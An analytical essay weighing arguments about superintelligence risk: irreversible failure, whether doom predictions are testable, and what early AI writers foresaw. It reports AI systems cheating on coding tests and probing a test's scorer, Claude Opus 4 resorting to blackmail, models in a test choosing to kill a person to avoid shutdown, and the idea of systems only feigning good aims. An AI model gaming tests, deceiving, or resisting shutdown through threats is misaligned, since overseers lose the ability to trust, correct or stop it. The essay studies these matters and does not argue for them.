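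The Comet was the first jet airliner. Two of them broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. The test showed that ordinary flights had been weakening the metal, and later aircraft were safer as a result. The people who had to learn from the crashes could do so because they were not on board.

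Suppose engineers build five versions of a machine. The first has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each later version has half the chance of the one before. If people can recover from disasters, they end up with a machine that has about a 1 per cent chance of causing one, after 0.4 disasters on average. If a disaster is final, the chance of getting through all five versions is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 ≈ 0.66

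so there is about a one-in-three chance that a disaster ends the process.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence is like this. Engineers can test their ideas only while a system is too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work once it is strong enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is no sharp line between these stages. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time at similar intermediate levels, where people can observe and correct problems. They add that OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing faults.

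Most of this disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker AI systems still hold for stronger ones. They may not, just as lessons from short bridges do not always hold for long ones. Barnett and colleagues are right that gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but it doesn't guarantee that the most dangerous fault will appear while people can still correct it.

### Whether anyone can refute the predictions

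Barnett and colleagues also argue, more basically, that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that friendly behaviour in today's chatbots is weak evidence of friendly aims, because companies trained the chatbots to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should think so without specific evidence.

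The two sides are discussing different parts of the same calculation. Suppose that a system with good aims and a system that is only playing along would each give friendly answers 99 per cent of the time. A friendly answer would then not change the odds of its being one or the other. For colleagues with cookies, the odds start out very favourable because people have long experience of one another. Nobody has comparable experience of machines far more capable than people, so the cookie example assumes favourable starting odds, which are what is in dispute. But the calculation doesn't support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that good aims are "vanishingly unlikely" either, and they have to rely on theory for that.

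The complaint is also inconsistent. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they also say it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. If the theory predicts that, it is testable and is doing badly. They suspect that its defenders reinterpret it whenever new evidence arrives. Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, their suspicion is reasonable, and the best way to test it is to look at predictions people wrote down before the systems existed.

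### What early writers foresaw

In a passage that Muehlhauser quoted in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell predicted that a system whose score leaves out some things people care about will often push those things to extremes. He summarized this as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Suppose a machine divides 100 litres of water a day between tomatoes, which get x litres, and roses, which get y. If its score is √x + √y, it scores highest by giving each 50 litres. If its score is only √x, it scores highest by giving the tomatoes all 100 litres, and the roses die. If the roses had their own water supply, harming them would not raise the score, so Russell's prediction applies mainly when the things left out of the score compete with the things included in it.

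AI systems have since behaved much as Russell described. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, regularly cheated on coding tasks. For example, if a programmer tests list-sorting software on three lists, a model can pass by storing the three correct answers instead of writing code that sorts. In the Hugging Face case, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scorer worked. LeCun's explanation, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is close to Russell's prediction, although LeCun meant it as reassurance.

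The prediction was good, but it relied partly on earlier observations. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims ran a simulation that bred virtual creatures and scored them on speed. Some grew tall and fell over, because falling is a quick way to move. By 2014 researchers had seen many small examples like this, and Russell added an explanation of why more capable systems would do it too. The warning did not prevent the behaviour, so although it is evidence that people can foresee such a fault, it is weaker evidence that foreseeing it helps.

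The second prediction is that a system with almost any goal will tend to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom did so again in 2014. In tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in a scenario that Anthropic had made up, models from several companies chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

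These results match the prediction, but their cause is unclear. The testers had designed extreme situations, and the models had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be shut down. Barnett and colleagues point out that blackmail is a very human thing to do. If models never trained on such stories still resisted shutdown, that would be much stronger evidence for Omohundro's explanation. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that nobody knows which of these cases have worrying causes.

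### What they missed

The early writers did not foresee the route AI would take. Brundage's list of the paths to superintelligence in Bostrom's book includes simulated brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, and AI in general, but not a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't expect systems as capable as today's to be so easy to make friendly.

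The way AI developed changed the problem researchers faced. Early writers often compared AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, quoted by Brundage, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Today's chatbots usually understand that this isn't what people mean. Bostrom had a partial defence, because he wrote that a superintelligence might understand what its makers meant and still not care. But a researcher in 2014 who had spent years teaching machines what people mean by "happy" would have seen language models solve much of that problem in a different way.

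People building AI systems also did not foresee how the technology would develop. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls spending at least ten years training systems to predict video and being surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text.

He also misjudged language models after they existed. His 2024 slides argued that their errors pile up. If each word or piece of a word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

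(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1 per cent, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1 per cent of the time. The slides listed mathematics and reasoning among the things such models were not good for. The formula assumes that a model can't notice and repair a mistake, but later systems check their work or produce many answers and choose the best. 박 reports that by October 2026 LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software when he said that AI mostly replays existing human knowledge. He can fairly answer that systems that search among many answers are no longer pure language models. Even so, he made the kind of error he expects from people who study a technology too early, though he was judging one that already existed.

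### Options beyond human imagination

The hardest things to foresee may be those that only a superintelligence would think of. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that this makes the danger hard to argue for. Sceptics want a detailed account of how a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. But if a person can describe a plan in detail, it does not take a superhuman mind to discover, so a detailed warning cannot be about something only a superintelligence would think of.

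In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tries to get round this with an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow shaped human beings to serve them, and has the humans write memoirs. In one, the ants have made people feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. So people breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies in order to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of a farm.

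Tighter controls cause other problems. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. When a fungus infects the ants, the humans can lead the sick ones away from the colony but may not make a medicine, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and ends up sending some of them through space at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would no longer be ants. He concludes that many current approaches to alignment suit systems less capable than a true superintelligence, and still thinks they are worth pursuing for those systems.

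The analogy has limits, as Conitzer acknowledges. It may exaggerate the gap between people and a superintelligence, because people might be able to follow its reasoning with enough time and help. Unlike ants, people can also recognise that they may be overlooking something. Formal models of unawareness show that this does not require knowing what it is. And someone who can't foresee any of a chess computer's moves can still predict that it will win. That prediction is enough for deciding whether to play, but it gives little help in designing a safe opponent.

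Conitzer's argument describes things that people cannot think of before they exist, but this doesn't rescue the conception claim. The ants in his story can't understand the anteater farms afterwards either, even with the farms all around them. If a superintelligence's options are beyond human understanding in this way, people will learn no more about them by waiting until it exists.
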